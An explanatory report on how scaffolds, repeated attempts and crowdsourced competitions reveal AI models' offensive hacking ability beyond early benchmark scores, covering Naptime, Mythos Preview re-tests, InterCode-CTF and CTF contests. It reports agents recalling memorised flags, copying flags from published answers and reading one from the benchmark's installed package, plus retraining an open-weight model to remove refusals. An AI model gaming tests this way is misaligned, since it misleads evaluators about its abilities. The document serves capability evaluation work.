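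Glazunov and Brand then noticed that many of the advanced programs contained an unintended flaw that made it much easier to cause a crash than the planted one did. After they removed it, the 76% score fell to 55%. In the fairest comparison, which uses the corrected tests and the better crash detection throughout, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 26% to 32% with one attempt and from 32% to 55% with 20.

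Higher scores were possible. On the uncorrected tests, doubling the step limit to 32 raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score with 20 attempts from 60% to 76%. Glazunov and Brand had not tuned Naptime extensively for the benchmark.

Weaker models gained much less. With 20 attempts on the buffer overflow tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 19% under Meta's procedure and 21% under Naptime. Glazunov and Brand thought that a model needs a certain level of skill before it can use several tools in sequence, though the missing sentence in the prompt may also have held GPT-3.5 Turbo back. If skill is the main reason, a margin based on an older model's gains could be too small for a stronger one.

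Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, attribute the rises to "straightforward agent modifications". Naptime's parts are simple, but specialists in finding software flaws had been working on it for about a year.

The rise from 5% to 100% is a poor guide to the margin a competent tester needs, because Meta's procedure involved almost no elicitation. A tester who had already given GPT-4 Turbo good tools and one attempt would have measured 71% on buffer overflow and 32% on the corrected advanced tests. Further attempts would have added 29 and 23 points. Those gains are still several times METR's 8 points, perhaps because a program crash is a clear signal of success. Someone looking for flaws in their own copy of a program can try many times and keep whatever works.

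### Small programs and real software

Bhatt and colleagues argued that although their tests were abstract, a model that solved them reliably would have made "a significant breakthrough in exploiting vulnerabilities". Two months later GPT-4 Turbo solved all the buffer overflow tests, but Glazunov and Brand saw no such breakthrough. They thought these tools still needed substantial progress before they could make a meaningful difference to security researchers' daily work.

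Project Naptime's researchers pointed out that each test program in *CYBERSECEVAL 2* always contains a flaw, and that the attacker always reaches it in the same simple way. The model could also read the whole program at once. Much of the work on real software is deciding where to look and understanding what an outsider can control in a large system. Meta's successor, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), describes its challenges as "toy, capture-the-flag style".

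The approach also worked on some real software. By November 2024 Google had developed Naptime into Big Sleep, a system built around Gemini 1.5 Pro. Willison reported in *From Naptime to Big Sleep* that it found a previously unknown memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The system was especially suited to finding variants of already reported flaws, which narrows the search. This one discovery shows that the system could find such a flaw, but it gives no success rate to compare with 76%.

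### Re-tests of the flaws that Mythos Preview found

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and it limited access to selected companies and open-source developers. If models already available could have found the same flaws, earlier tests of those models had missed a great deal of their hacking ability.

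AISLE, a security company, soon claimed something close to this. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Fort, tested small, mostly open-weight models on flaws that Anthropic had publicised. AISLE sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws and can run it on models from different developers. It therefore benefits if customers believe, as Fort argues, that the system around a model matters more than access to one restricted model. Fort published the full transcripts, so critics could check his prompts.

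Fort extracted the function that contained each flaw, added some context and asked eight models about it in a single message, without tools. All eight, including one that used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, recognised a flaw in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, where the code copies data from the network without checking its length. Results varied widely on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system. One model recovered the full explanation, another got part of it, and one declared the code secure.

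The OpenBSD prompt gave the models a strong hint by telling them to consider how certain comparisons behave when a counter wraps around, which is central to the flaw. A penetration tester's essay, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, objects that such hints leave the model little to discover. Fort himself called the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search, but argued that a well-designed scaffold would narrow the search to similar pieces of code.

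A reader then found that one of the models still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the corrected code. Fort ran seven models on both versions, usually three times each. They flagged the faulty code in all 20 runs, but also flagged the corrected code in 13 of 19. A model that called everything vulnerable would have got a perfect score on the original test. The results on faulty code alone are therefore weak evidence that these models could find flaws in practice.

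### Finding a flaw without being shown it

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which sells code-scanning products, tested how much the narrowing had helped. Its researchers gave five models the entire file containing each flaw and a simple request to find the vulnerability, eight times per model. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, among the strongest publicly available at the time. In 80 runs, a model named the right function as its main finding only three times, and no answer was fully correct.

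When the researchers supplied only the faulty function, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the nature of the FreeBSD flaw in all 24 runs. Opus 4.6 fully explained the OpenBSD flaw in one of eight tries, GPT-5.4 explained only parts of it, and Gemini missed it every time.

Opus 4.6 did much better in a different set-up. Vidoc Security, another security vendor, ran it and GPT-5.4 inside an open-source coding agent for *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it each time. In Semgrep's tests, Opus 4.6 had missed that flaw in all eight whole-file runs. The agent probably explains part of the difference, though the two teams' prompts may have contributed. Vidoc spent less than $30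 per file. Its two models only partially analysed flaws in two other programs.

In *System Over Model*, Fort answered the objection about hand-picked code with a simple scanner. In the scanner, a cheap model summarises each file, looks for flaws, and reviews its own findings several times, using a search tool to check them against the rest of the code. Fort tested six models on the file with the FreeBSD flaw. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in 1 of 18 runs on the corrected version, far better than in the single-message test.

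He then ran the scanner, with a small OpenAI model, over the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own review, and Fort's team examined the best 30 to 40 with coding assistants. Several were real, previously unfixed bugs, and the FreeBSD maintainer responsible for that code confirmed one of them. Everything, including a scan of OpenBSD and the tests on known flaws, cost under $100 in model fees.

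These new bugs are the best evidence in AISLE's favour, because nobody knew the answers and so nobody could have steered the models towards them. But they don't show that small models can match Mythos Preview on harder flaws. Fort did not report rediscovering the OpenBSD flaw, and his scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's main product had found earlier. In a reply to critics, Fort cited a University of California, Berkeley tally in which AISLE led Anthropic on several counts of newly found flaws. That tally compares the two organisations' output, which also depends on staff, spending and time, and AISLE uses a range of models, including large ones.

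An independent re-run showed that this approach produces false alarms. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar, a security blogger who sells a course on such methods, ran Fort's scanner over about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Both models missed the known flaw on the first run. When the blogger repeated the scan on the faulty file, one model found the flaw in all 17 runs, and the other model's finding survived review in 11 of 14. The first runs had wrongly suggested that the models couldn't find the flaw.

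The blogger read all 30 findings that the first model had marked as valid, and only one was a real defect. A further stage, in which the same model checked whether an attacker could reach the suspect code, cut the 30 to five. When the blogger tested this stage separately, it kept the known flaw. By comparison, outside firms reviewed 1,900 candidate flaws from Mythos Preview and confirmed 1,726 (91%), according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Another 21,119 had received no outside review, and the reviewed ones may not be typical.

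Independent analysts found it hard to say how far ahead Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that spending on the search surged at the same time as the number of reported flaws, so earlier models might have found many of them with the same money. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. AISLE found six of the 18 flaws that curl had recently disclosed, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was probably mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws matter.

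None of these re-tests measures how many points the older models gained after release, because nobody had scored those models on the same flaws before. The results do suggest that testers would have underestimated the models by asking one question about a whole file.

The case for a hidden ability is weaker for building working attacks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, wrote that Mythos Preview's ability to build them had worried Anthropic most about the model. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, mostly tests of exploit building, and put the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Fort had asked his models only to describe how an attack might work. He expected tools to narrow the gap but did not test this.

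## The InterCode-CTF benchmark, from 40% to over 90%

Besides Naptime, Petrov and Volkov cite InterCode-CTF as a second case in which early tests missed much of a model's hacking ability. The best published score on this set of 100 capture-the-flag tasks rose from 40% in 2023 to 95% in December 2024. Part of that rise came from dropping broken tasks and allowing more attempts. One team ran the same model in a weak and a strong scaffold, which makes it possible to estimate how much of the rise came from the scaffold.

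### The tasks and the first score

*Language Agents as Hackers* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) takes its 100 tasks from picoCTF, a hacking competition for high-school students. Two of the researchers solved and rebuilt all the tasks in six hours, averaging 3.5 minutes per task. A third of the tasks test general skills, such as finding a piece of text in a file. Another 27 involve working out what a program does, 19 are about cryptography and 15 are about recovering data from files and disk images. Only six require the agent to exploit a flaw in a program or website, so a high score is weak evidence that an agent can attack real systems.

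The tasks run in a scaffold that the same group had described in *InterCode* (2023). The model works at a command line and has ten turns to submit the correct flag. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks, each in four turns or fewer. When its first idea failed, it tended to repeat the same command with small changes. Yang and colleagues, who had made no serious attempt at elicitation, concluded that language agents could not do multi-step hacking tasks "out-of-the-box".

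### The later scores

In March 2024 Google DeepMind published tests of dangerous capabilities in which its Gemini 1.0 models solved 24 of 81 InterCode-CTF tasks. Google's report on the models, *Gemini* (2023), describes hacking tests in which they had a command line and struggled with longer exploration and planning. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) calls the InterCode-CTF result poor and notes that Gemini Ultra 1.0, the largest model, only slightly beat Lemur-70B-Chat, an open model.

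EnIGMA, an agent from September 2024, solved 72 of 100 tasks with access to interactive tools, which are programs such as debuggers that stay open and wait for further input. Three months later, an agent from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the hacking abilities of AI systems, solved 81 of 85 tasks without interactive tools (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*).

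| Date | Team or agent | Model | Scaffold | Attempts per task | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Yang and colleagues | GPT-4 | command line, 10 turns | 1 | 40 of 100 |
| March 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.0 | command line | | 24 of 81 |
| September 2024 | EnIGMA | | interactive tools | | 72 of 100 |
| December 2024 | Palisade Research | GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning | reasoning and planning steps, 30 turns | up to 5 | 81 of 85 |

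The table has blanks because Turtayev and colleagues, who collected the two middle scores, don't list EnIGMA's model or the number of attempts behind either score. The table is also a poor guide to progress because the model, scaffold and task list all change from row to row.

### What Palisade changed

Palisade's team began with an agent much like the original one. It had ten turns, remembered only its last five commands and saw only the first 500 characters of each output. After reading the logs, the team gave the agent its full history and up to 3,500 characters of each output, and installed the software the model had been trying to use. It also turned on an OpenAI feature called structured output, which forces each reply into a fixed format so that the scaffold can always read the command.

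Turtayev and colleagues then tried several published ways of organising an agent's work. They credit the largest improvement to ReAct, which alternates reasoning and action and which METR had also tried. An early ReAct agent, using GPT-4o alone and ten turns per task, solved 83% of the tasks. METR's ReAct agent had done poorly, so agents described as using the same method can perform very differently. Exploring several lines of action in parallel added little on tasks this simple.

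The final agent had 30 turns. Before the twelfth, OpenAI's o1-preview, a stronger reasoning model, wrote one plan, and GPT-4o did everything else. Petrov and Volkov report that the whole effort took five weeks.

Turtayev and colleagues then changed one part of the final agent at a time and ran it again with up to five attempts per task:

| Version of the agent | Solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| Full agent | 81 |
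| GPT-4o plans instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| No extra software installed | 78 |
| Commands stopped after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| No structured output | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, replaces GPT-4o | 71 |

Apart from the choice of model, structured output mattered most. Without it the agent solved eight fewer tasks, probably because the scaffold misread some of its commands, which METR would call a spurious failure. Each of the other changes reduced the total by two to four tasks. Differences that small could be due to chance, since the team had seen the same agent solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

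The comparison probably understates how much each part matters. An agent that solves nearly every task may still solve most of them without a useful feature, and five attempts per task can hide its absence. Turtayev and colleagues also did not test removing the reasoning step, which they considered the most important part, or removing several parts at once.

### Why some sources give 92% and others 95%

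Turtayev and colleagues report 95% in their abstract because their full agent, which used a second model to help with planning, solved 81 of the 85 tasks. Petrov and Volkov give 92% for the same study because they use the version in which GPT-4o did its own planning. That version solved 79 tasks, or 92.9% (the study rounds its percentages down).

The 92% is the better figure for a post-release gain because it comes from a single model. Petrov and Volkov compare it with the original 40%, which they also attribute to GPT-4o. But Yang and colleagues had used GPT-4, so the rise from 40% to 92% involves a change of model.

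### Where the rise came from

Palisade also ran GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-preview in the starting scaffold, and these runs allow a rough division of the rise:

| Step | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original study, 100 tasks | 40 | 40% |
| GPT-4, starting scaffold, 85 tasks, one attempt | 40 | 47% |
| GPT-4o instead of GPT-4 | 26 | 30% |
| GPT-4o, ten attempts | 43 | 50% |
| GPT-4o, final scaffold, five attempts | 79 | 92% |
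| The same, with o1-preview planning | 81 | 95% |

The shorter task list accounts for about 7 points. Palisade removed 12 tasks that needed online resources that no longer existed, two that required the model to look at images and one whose answer was out of date. If it had counted all 15 as failures, its best score would have been 81%. The exclusions seem fair, because nobody could have solved most of those tasks in 2024, but they differ between teams. Turtayev and colleagues report that DeepMind dropped the same 15 and seven more. That would leave 78 tasks, but DeepMind's score is out of 81, so one of the counts must be slightly wrong. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), which used the benchmark to measure gains from retraining, left out ten.

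GPT-4o, the newer general model, solved 14 fewer tasks than GPT-4 in the starting scaffold. Switching to o1-preview would have helped, since it solved 49 tasks in one attempt, but the final agent used it only for planning.

The GPT-4o rows show how much the score changed with the model held fixed. Ten attempts per task raised it from 30% to 50%. If every task had been equally hard, ten attempts at a 30% success rate would have solved about 97% of them, so roughly half the tasks were probably almost out of reach with the earlier scaffold. The final scaffold added another 42 points with half as many attempts, bringing the score to 92%, a total gain of 62 points.

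That is a large gain, but it started from an agent with very little memory of its earlier actions. A tester who had begun with the early ReAct agent would have measured 83%, and the later work would have added only about 9 points. This is close to METR's 8 points, but it is less informative because the benchmark had only 17 points left to gain.

Another reason to discount the 62 points is that Palisade's team did not follow METR's recommendation to keep practice and test tasks separate. It read logs from the tasks it later reported results on and chose software to suit them, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new tasks. Palisade's later open competitions were a better test of that.

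### Memorised solutions

People who solve a capture-the-flag task often publish a write-up that explains the steps and sometimes includes the flag. The InterCode-CTF files are also public, and each task's folder contains the answer. Because developers train language models on web text, a model trained after these pages appeared may have seen them. It may then reproduce the flag from its training data, or follow a method it learned there instead of working one out. Either would raise its score, and a tester comparing it with an older model will count the increase as skill.

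Some developers deliberately train models on write-ups. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that improved by 13.1 points on three hacking benchmarks after its developers fine-tuned it on 6,188 write-ups from 543 competitions. The survey warns that training and test tasks may come from the same competitions, and recommends standard rules to keep them apart.

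Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade suspected that memorized benchmark data had helped their agent. An earlier version, based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, sometimes gave up and submitted flags from unrelated tasks. In another run, the agent visited the website for a different task and returned that task's flag. To test for memorization, the team asked an agent to submit flags without solving anything. It got nine right, seven of them within two turns, which the team took as a sign that those tasks were easy. They concluded that GPT's training data probably included part of the benchmark, and that this might explain why GPT models began ahead of Gemini.

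Memorization is unlikely to explain most of GPT-4o's rise, because the model had memorized the same material in both scaffolds. Even if all nine of those flags came from memory, at least 70 of the 79 solved tasks would remain, far more than the 26 it started with. However, the test detects only flags that a model can recite on request. It misses remembered methods, which a better scaffold might help the model use.

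A scaffold can also produce a false gain by giving the agent access to the web. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) added web search to an agent called D-CIPHER, and its success rate on NYU CTF Bench, a set of older university-competition tasks, rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 cases of the agent turning to published answers, and in 63 of them it copied the flag itself. Once, it installed the benchmark's own software package and read the flag from there. Banning web search is an imperfect fix, because human competitors routinely use it to look up techniques.

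Researchers have tried several other checks, but none settles the matter. When Lee and colleagues told two models to ignore anything they already knew about a task, the number of solved problems fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. But a model cannot forget on instruction, and a drop of that size could be partly chance. The researchers also entered agents in five live competitions in 2025, whose tasks were too new for any model to have seen. Success rates averaged 6.3%, compared with 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench. Competition ratings suggest the two sets were about equally hard, but Lee and colleagues call the ratings a coarse measure and describe their own results as suggestive.

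*AICrypto* (2025) points the other way. Of its 150 cryptography tasks, 85 have official solutions online. Models did no better on those 85 than on the other 65, and tended to do worse. Unofficial write-ups of the 65 may exist, though, so models' exposure to solutions may not differ much between the two groups.

The most direct check is to read how each agent got its flag, as Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) did in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* for six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on InterCode-CTF and three other benchmarks. They traced 1,056 recovered flags with the help of two AI judges and human reviewers. In 72.9% of cases the agent carried out an attack, and in another 10.9% it worked out the answer by reasoning. Most of the rest were flags the agent came across without an attack. Only 17 came from memory or looking up an answer.

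In one InterCode-CTF case, DeepSeek V4 Pro needed to download a program but could not reach the server. Its output called the challenge "well-known" and gave the correct flag from memory. Milner and colleagues could spot this because the agent had done no work to find the flag. A model that follows a memorized method would count as a real solver, so 17 is a minimum.

### The benchmark in 2026

InterCode-CTF is now too easy to distinguish between strong models. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, included it in a 2026 study, and Doroshenko, who tracks benchmark results in a newsletter, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 100% with one attempt per task and a budget of 2 million tokens. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025) estimates that the tasks take a person between ten seconds and ten minutes. In the Lyptus study, the best models had a 50% time horizon of about three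 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. When Lyptus raised the budget to 10 million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, a gain that can't show up on a benchmark that models already solve completely.

The benchmark is still useful for testing less capable models. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) uses it for small models that people can run on their own machines.

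Models can score low even on a saturated benchmark when the testing is poor. The median model in Milner and colleagues' study recovered 79% of the InterCode-CTF flags, less than GPT-4o had recovered two years earlier. Each model ran in D-CIPHER's default configuration, with roughly one attempt per task and spending capped at $3, and some tasks probably depended on files that the agents could not download.

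The same thing happened on Cybench, a harder set of 40 competition tasks. According to an online summary, *Cybench*, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the tasks that Anthropic runs, on every attempt. Milner and colleagues' median model recovered 36% of the flags. Some of their six models are weaker than Anthropic's, but the gap is so large that the $3 limit and the scaffold probably explain much of it.

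## Open hacking competitions as a test of missed ability

Milner and colleagues recorded low scores using one scaffold and one spending cap, so their study alone does not show how much better the same models can do. In 2025 Palisade Research tried to make results depend less on a single evaluator's skill. It invited anyone to build an AI agent, entered the agents in public hacking competitions and took the best result as its estimate of what AI could do. Palisade called this crowdsourced elicitation and proposed "elicitation bounties", or prizes for the best agents, as a cheap way to keep the estimate current.

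If one entrant's agent solves a task without human help, current models can do that task, even if the other agents did badly. METR suggested having a second team try to beat an evaluator's score, and a competition provides many such teams at once. The tasks are usually new, so agents cannot recall the answers. Human teams attempt the same tasks with the same time limit.

More tries also raise the best result in a competition, just as repeated attempts raise a single agent's score. A competition's top score can therefore exceed an in-house score even if no entrant has a better scaffold.

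### AI vs Humans and Cyber Apocalypse

Palisade held the first event, AI vs Humans, in March 2025 with Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises and competitions. Entrants had 48 hours for 20 tasks in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). According to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), five of the eight AI teams solved 19 tasks and a sixth solved 18. About 150 of the 403 human teams took an active part, and 19 solved all 20 tasks.

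The best AI team came 20th, which Palisade reports as the top 5%. The field behind that percentage includes human teams that registered and did little or nothing. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) puts the field at 161 teams, which makes 20th place the top 12%.

The competition ranked tied teams by speed, so the order of the AI teams is weak evidence of who got the most out of a model. Anthropic's entry solved 19 tasks and came 30th overall and fourth among the AI teams, but the researcher running it started it 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculates that an on-time start would have put it 22nd overall and first among the AI teams.

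The second event, Cyber Apocalypse, was much larger, with 8,129 teams and 77 flags in 11 categories. Palisade puts the best AI result in the top 10%. The company Alias Robotics entered an agent called CAI. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report in *Cybersecurity AI* that it captured 30 flags in three hours and ranked 22nd when they switched it off. It finished 859th, just outside the top 10%. The 22nd place overstates how well CAI did against human teams, because they could spread their work over three days. The final ranking understates what CAI might have done with the remaining 69 hours.

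Palisade says the AI teams won $7,500 across the two events, while Hack The Box lists $7,500 as the prize pool for the first event alone.

Palisade also used the competitions to estimate a time horizon without paying anyone to sit a test, because the human teams' results show how long each task takes people. Using METR's method, it estimated that agents could reliably solve tasks that take a median human participant an hour or less. AISI's horizons are based on the times of experts, who are faster than the median entrant, so the figures are not comparable. Competition times are also imprecise, since a team may work on several tasks at once or stop to sleep.

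### How far apart the AI teams were

In AI vs Humans, the median AI team solved 19 of the 20 tasks, the same number as the best AI team. If scaffold-building matters a great deal, the teams' scores should have been far apart. They probably weren't because those 19 tasks were too easy to separate competent agents. No AI team solved the remaining task, which was also the hardest for people, with only about 14% of the participating human teams solving it.

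Hack The Box repeated the design in November 2025 with newer models and a harder set of 36 tasks in nine fields, in a 72-hour event called NeuroGrid. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 AI teams with 958 human teams that attempted at least one task. The best AI team solved 32 tasks and the best human team solved all 36. Of the AI teams, 33 solved none, and the rest solved an average of 27%, or about ten tasks.

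Together, the AI teams solved all but three of the tasks, 33 in total, one more than the best team solved alone. An evaluator with only the best team's result would have missed very little of what the field could do, but with only an average team's result would have missed two thirds of it.

CAI won with 41 of the 45 flags (some tasks had several), only three more than the fifth-placed entrant. NeuroGrid's entrants chose their own models and budgets, so the gap between the best and the average reflects differences in scaffold, model, spending and effort. Some teams with no solves may have failed to get an agent running.

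### The spread with the same model

The best evidence on scaffolds comes from an experiment run alongside a 24-hour student competition. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran four agents with three Anthropic models on the event's 17 new tasks. Two of the agents were general assistants, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and a proprietary agent whose developers the study does not name. The other two, from New York University (NYU) and the Cybench benchmark, were built for capture-the-flag tasks.

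| Agent | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 | Model fees with Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary agent | 12 | 10 | 3 | $96 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 | about $57 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 | about $97 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 | about $34 |

The middle columns give tasks solved out of 17. The last three cost figures are sums of the study's average costs per task.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best agent solved 12 of the 17 tasks and the worst solved 3, a difference of 53 percentage points. Switching the best agent from Sonnet 4.5 to Haiku 3.5, a smaller and older model, lowered its score by the same amount. With so few tasks, a difference between 12 and 7 solved could be luck, but the difference between 12 and 3 is very unlikely to be. The agents ranked in the same order with Opus 4.1.

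Tang and colleagues attribute the gap between 12 and 7 to the agents' tools. Spending does not explain it, because the NYU agent cost as much as the winner. The two specialised agents limited the model to custom commands or a fixed set of programs, while the general assistants let it run ordinary commands and install whatever it needed. The NYU agent's network tool, for example, could not keep an interactive session open, and the agent failed both web tasks. METR would probably classify such failures as spurious.

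An evaluator who used the published Cybench agent would have reported 18% for a model that could reach 71%. Starting with Claude Code would have given 65%, one task short of the best result. A poor scaffold can therefore hide most of a model's ability, but specialists may add little to a good general agent. METR found something similar in 2024, when the elaborate AutoGPT scaffold did worse than METR's own basic one.

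With the weakest model, three of the four agents solved three tasks each and the fourth solved one. As with GPT-3.5 Turbo in the Naptime tests, good tools did little for a model that could not use them. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), a review of the field, reports that in every benchmark it covers, the gap between a bare model and the same model in an agent is larger than the gap between successive model generations. Tang and colleagues' results support this only for models strong enough to use the tools.

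The fifth-placed entrant at NeuroGrid, a lone developer called 0ca (2025), in *Neurogrid CTF*, described what each change to the set-up added:

| Set-up | Further tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Own scaffold, BoxPwnr, with a free Grok model | 8 |
| BoxPwnr with Gemini 3 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 | 10 |
| Sonnet 4.5 in Cursor, a code editor, with more human involvement | 5 |
| Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | 3 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 4 |

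Even a strong competition entry can fall well short of what its models could do. Sonnet 4.5 solved only four tasks in BoxPwnr, then eight outside it. Part of this gain must come from the extra attempts, and a person was steering the model in Cursor. To save money, 0ca didn't use Codex until the last day, when it solved two hard tasks and two medium ones.

A small scaffold can do well in these contests. Tencent Cloud's *Tsec-Hackathon*, the record of two Chinese contests for automated hacking agents, lists an agent with 100 lines of code and no tuning in fourth place in November 2025. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU team claims second place globally in AI cybersecurity hackathon* (2025) reports that 238 teams competed. When Tencent Cloud repeated the contest in April 2026, the winner used separate managing, solving and observing agents and ran seven models in parallel. The third-placed team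 chose not to give its agents fixed roles and was the only one to solve every task.

In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) of Palisade entered three live contests with GPT-5. They pasted tasks into ChatGPT or used Codex, with a prompt of a few sentences, and placed 25th of 368 teams, 49th of 474 and 43rd of 518. GPT-5 solved only ten tasks across all three contests, so the high ranks partly reflect how many human teams solve one or two tasks and stop.

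### Hidden tasks and equal budgets

Berkeley RDI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, removed some of these complications in its contest *AgentCTF × AgentXploit* (2026), which closed in March 2026. Every agent had $10 of model credit and 15 minutes per task. Entrants could practise on ten tasks, and the organisers then scored each agent on those ten and ten hidden ones. Berkeley RDI published the practice score and the average over all 20 tasks, so the hidden score is twice the average minus the practice score.

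| Team, in final order | Practice tasks | Hidden tasks (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| CyberForge | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Lyraix AI | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| DeoGaze | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| SafeAI | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Hestia | 4.5 | 2.7 |

DeoGaze had the best practice score of the five teams but the second-worst hidden score, so a contest without hidden tasks would have had a different winner. On average, the teams scored 22% lower on the hidden tasks. Those tasks may have been harder, but Lyraix AI did equally well on both sets, which suggests that some of the others had fitted their agents to the practice tasks. METR's rule about separate practice and test tasks is meant to address this problem.

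The equal budgets make this a fairer comparison of agents than NeuroGrid, although entrants still chose their models and Berkeley RDI did not publish which ones. The tasks also used already disclosed flaws, so a model may have encountered descriptions of them.

### What a competition costs

For an organiser, $7,500 is cheap compared with in-house work. Palisade's work on InterCode-CTF took five weeks. Five weeks of one researcher's time, at an assumed $200,000 a year, costs about $19,000 before model fees.

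The comparison makes competitions look cheaper than they are because entrants bear most of the cost. The $750 that CAI won as the top AI team in AI vs Humans would not pay for building it, but Alias Robotics could also use a win to advertise its product. The $96 of model time used by Tang and colleagues' best agent excludes the cost of developing it. An organiser who relied on bounties alone would need companies and hobbyists to keep entering for the publicity.

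Teams put in more effort when more money is available. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe NeuroGrid's first prize as $50,000, though 0ca says that this was the total for the top three, in AI credits. Tencent Cloud lists prizes totalling 220,000 yuan, roughly $30,000, and the team that solved every task spent 7,692 yuan. In the AI Cyber Challenge, where agents found and repaired software flaws, three AI companies each gave every finalist $50,000 in model credits. DARPA, the US defence research agency that ran the challenge, reports that teams spent about $152 per task. That is about 27 times what Tang and colleagues' best agent spent per task, and the challenge's tasks were much closer to real software.

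### Where the method is weak

Teams choose whether to enter a competition, and a field as small as the eight teams in AI vs Humans may not include the people who are best at getting hacking skill out of a model. Criminals and intelligence services have good reason to stay away or to hold back their best methods. A competition result, like an in-house test result, is therefore a lower bound on what outsiders can achieve.

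The amount of human help varies from team to team. *CAI* (2025), an earlier paper by the developers of the AI vs Humans entry, describes that entry as "mostly autonomous", and NeuroGrid allowed human oversight throughout. Small interventions can matter. Tang and colleagues asked the developers of the proprietary agent to revisit its five failed tasks with a person watching. With this help, the agent solved two more and moved from second place to first. On one of these tasks, it had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a screen, and a person told it to read the code instead. An agent in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* rose from the 88th percentile of human teams to the 94th when a person could step in. Such gains should count when estimating what a skilled attacker could do with a model, but not when estimating what the model can do alone.

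Competition tasks also follow familiar patterns and, like AISI's ranges, have no defenders. Their difficulty matters just as much, and an organiser can get almost any score by choosing the event. In spring 2025 Anthropic's model solved 19 of 20 tasks in AI vs Humans and none at PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, two of the hardest contests. Contests may also publish too little to be useful as measurements. CSAW's *Agentic Automated CTF 2025* (2025), for example, lists its winners without their scores. Its 50 tasks were also public, with the flags in their files.

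Comparisons between AI and human competitors have become less reliable since 2025. In Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. In *The CTF scene is dead*, a May 2026 essay, a player from a leading international team argues that open scoreboards no longer measure human skill cleanly. Future organisers will need supervised human entrants or another source of human solve times.

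Timing is the hardest problem to fix. Most entrants can use only publicly available models, so a competition finds missed ability after the developer has decided to release the model. The results can also take months to appear. Hack The Box published its analysis of NeuroGrid four months after the event. A developer could give selected teams a new model before release, but restricting entry would lose some of the variety that makes a crowd useful.

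## Gains available to people who hold the model's weights

Many competition entrants used models that a company hosts on its own computers. The company can monitor requests, block some of them, close accounts or withdraw the model. It loses these controls once it publishes the weights, the model's learned parameters, because anyone can then copy and share them and run the model on their own machine. There they can retrain the model as well as prompt it. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could do the same.

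Retraining can also remove a model's refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained gpt-oss, an open-weight model from their employer, OpenAI, until it refused almost no unsafe prompts. Its scores on general benchmarks stayed intact. Someone who holds the weights can therefore start from roughly the "helpful-only" version that official testers get, and a safety margin has to cover the hacking skill that person can add to it.

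### What an attacker can do with $36 of computing

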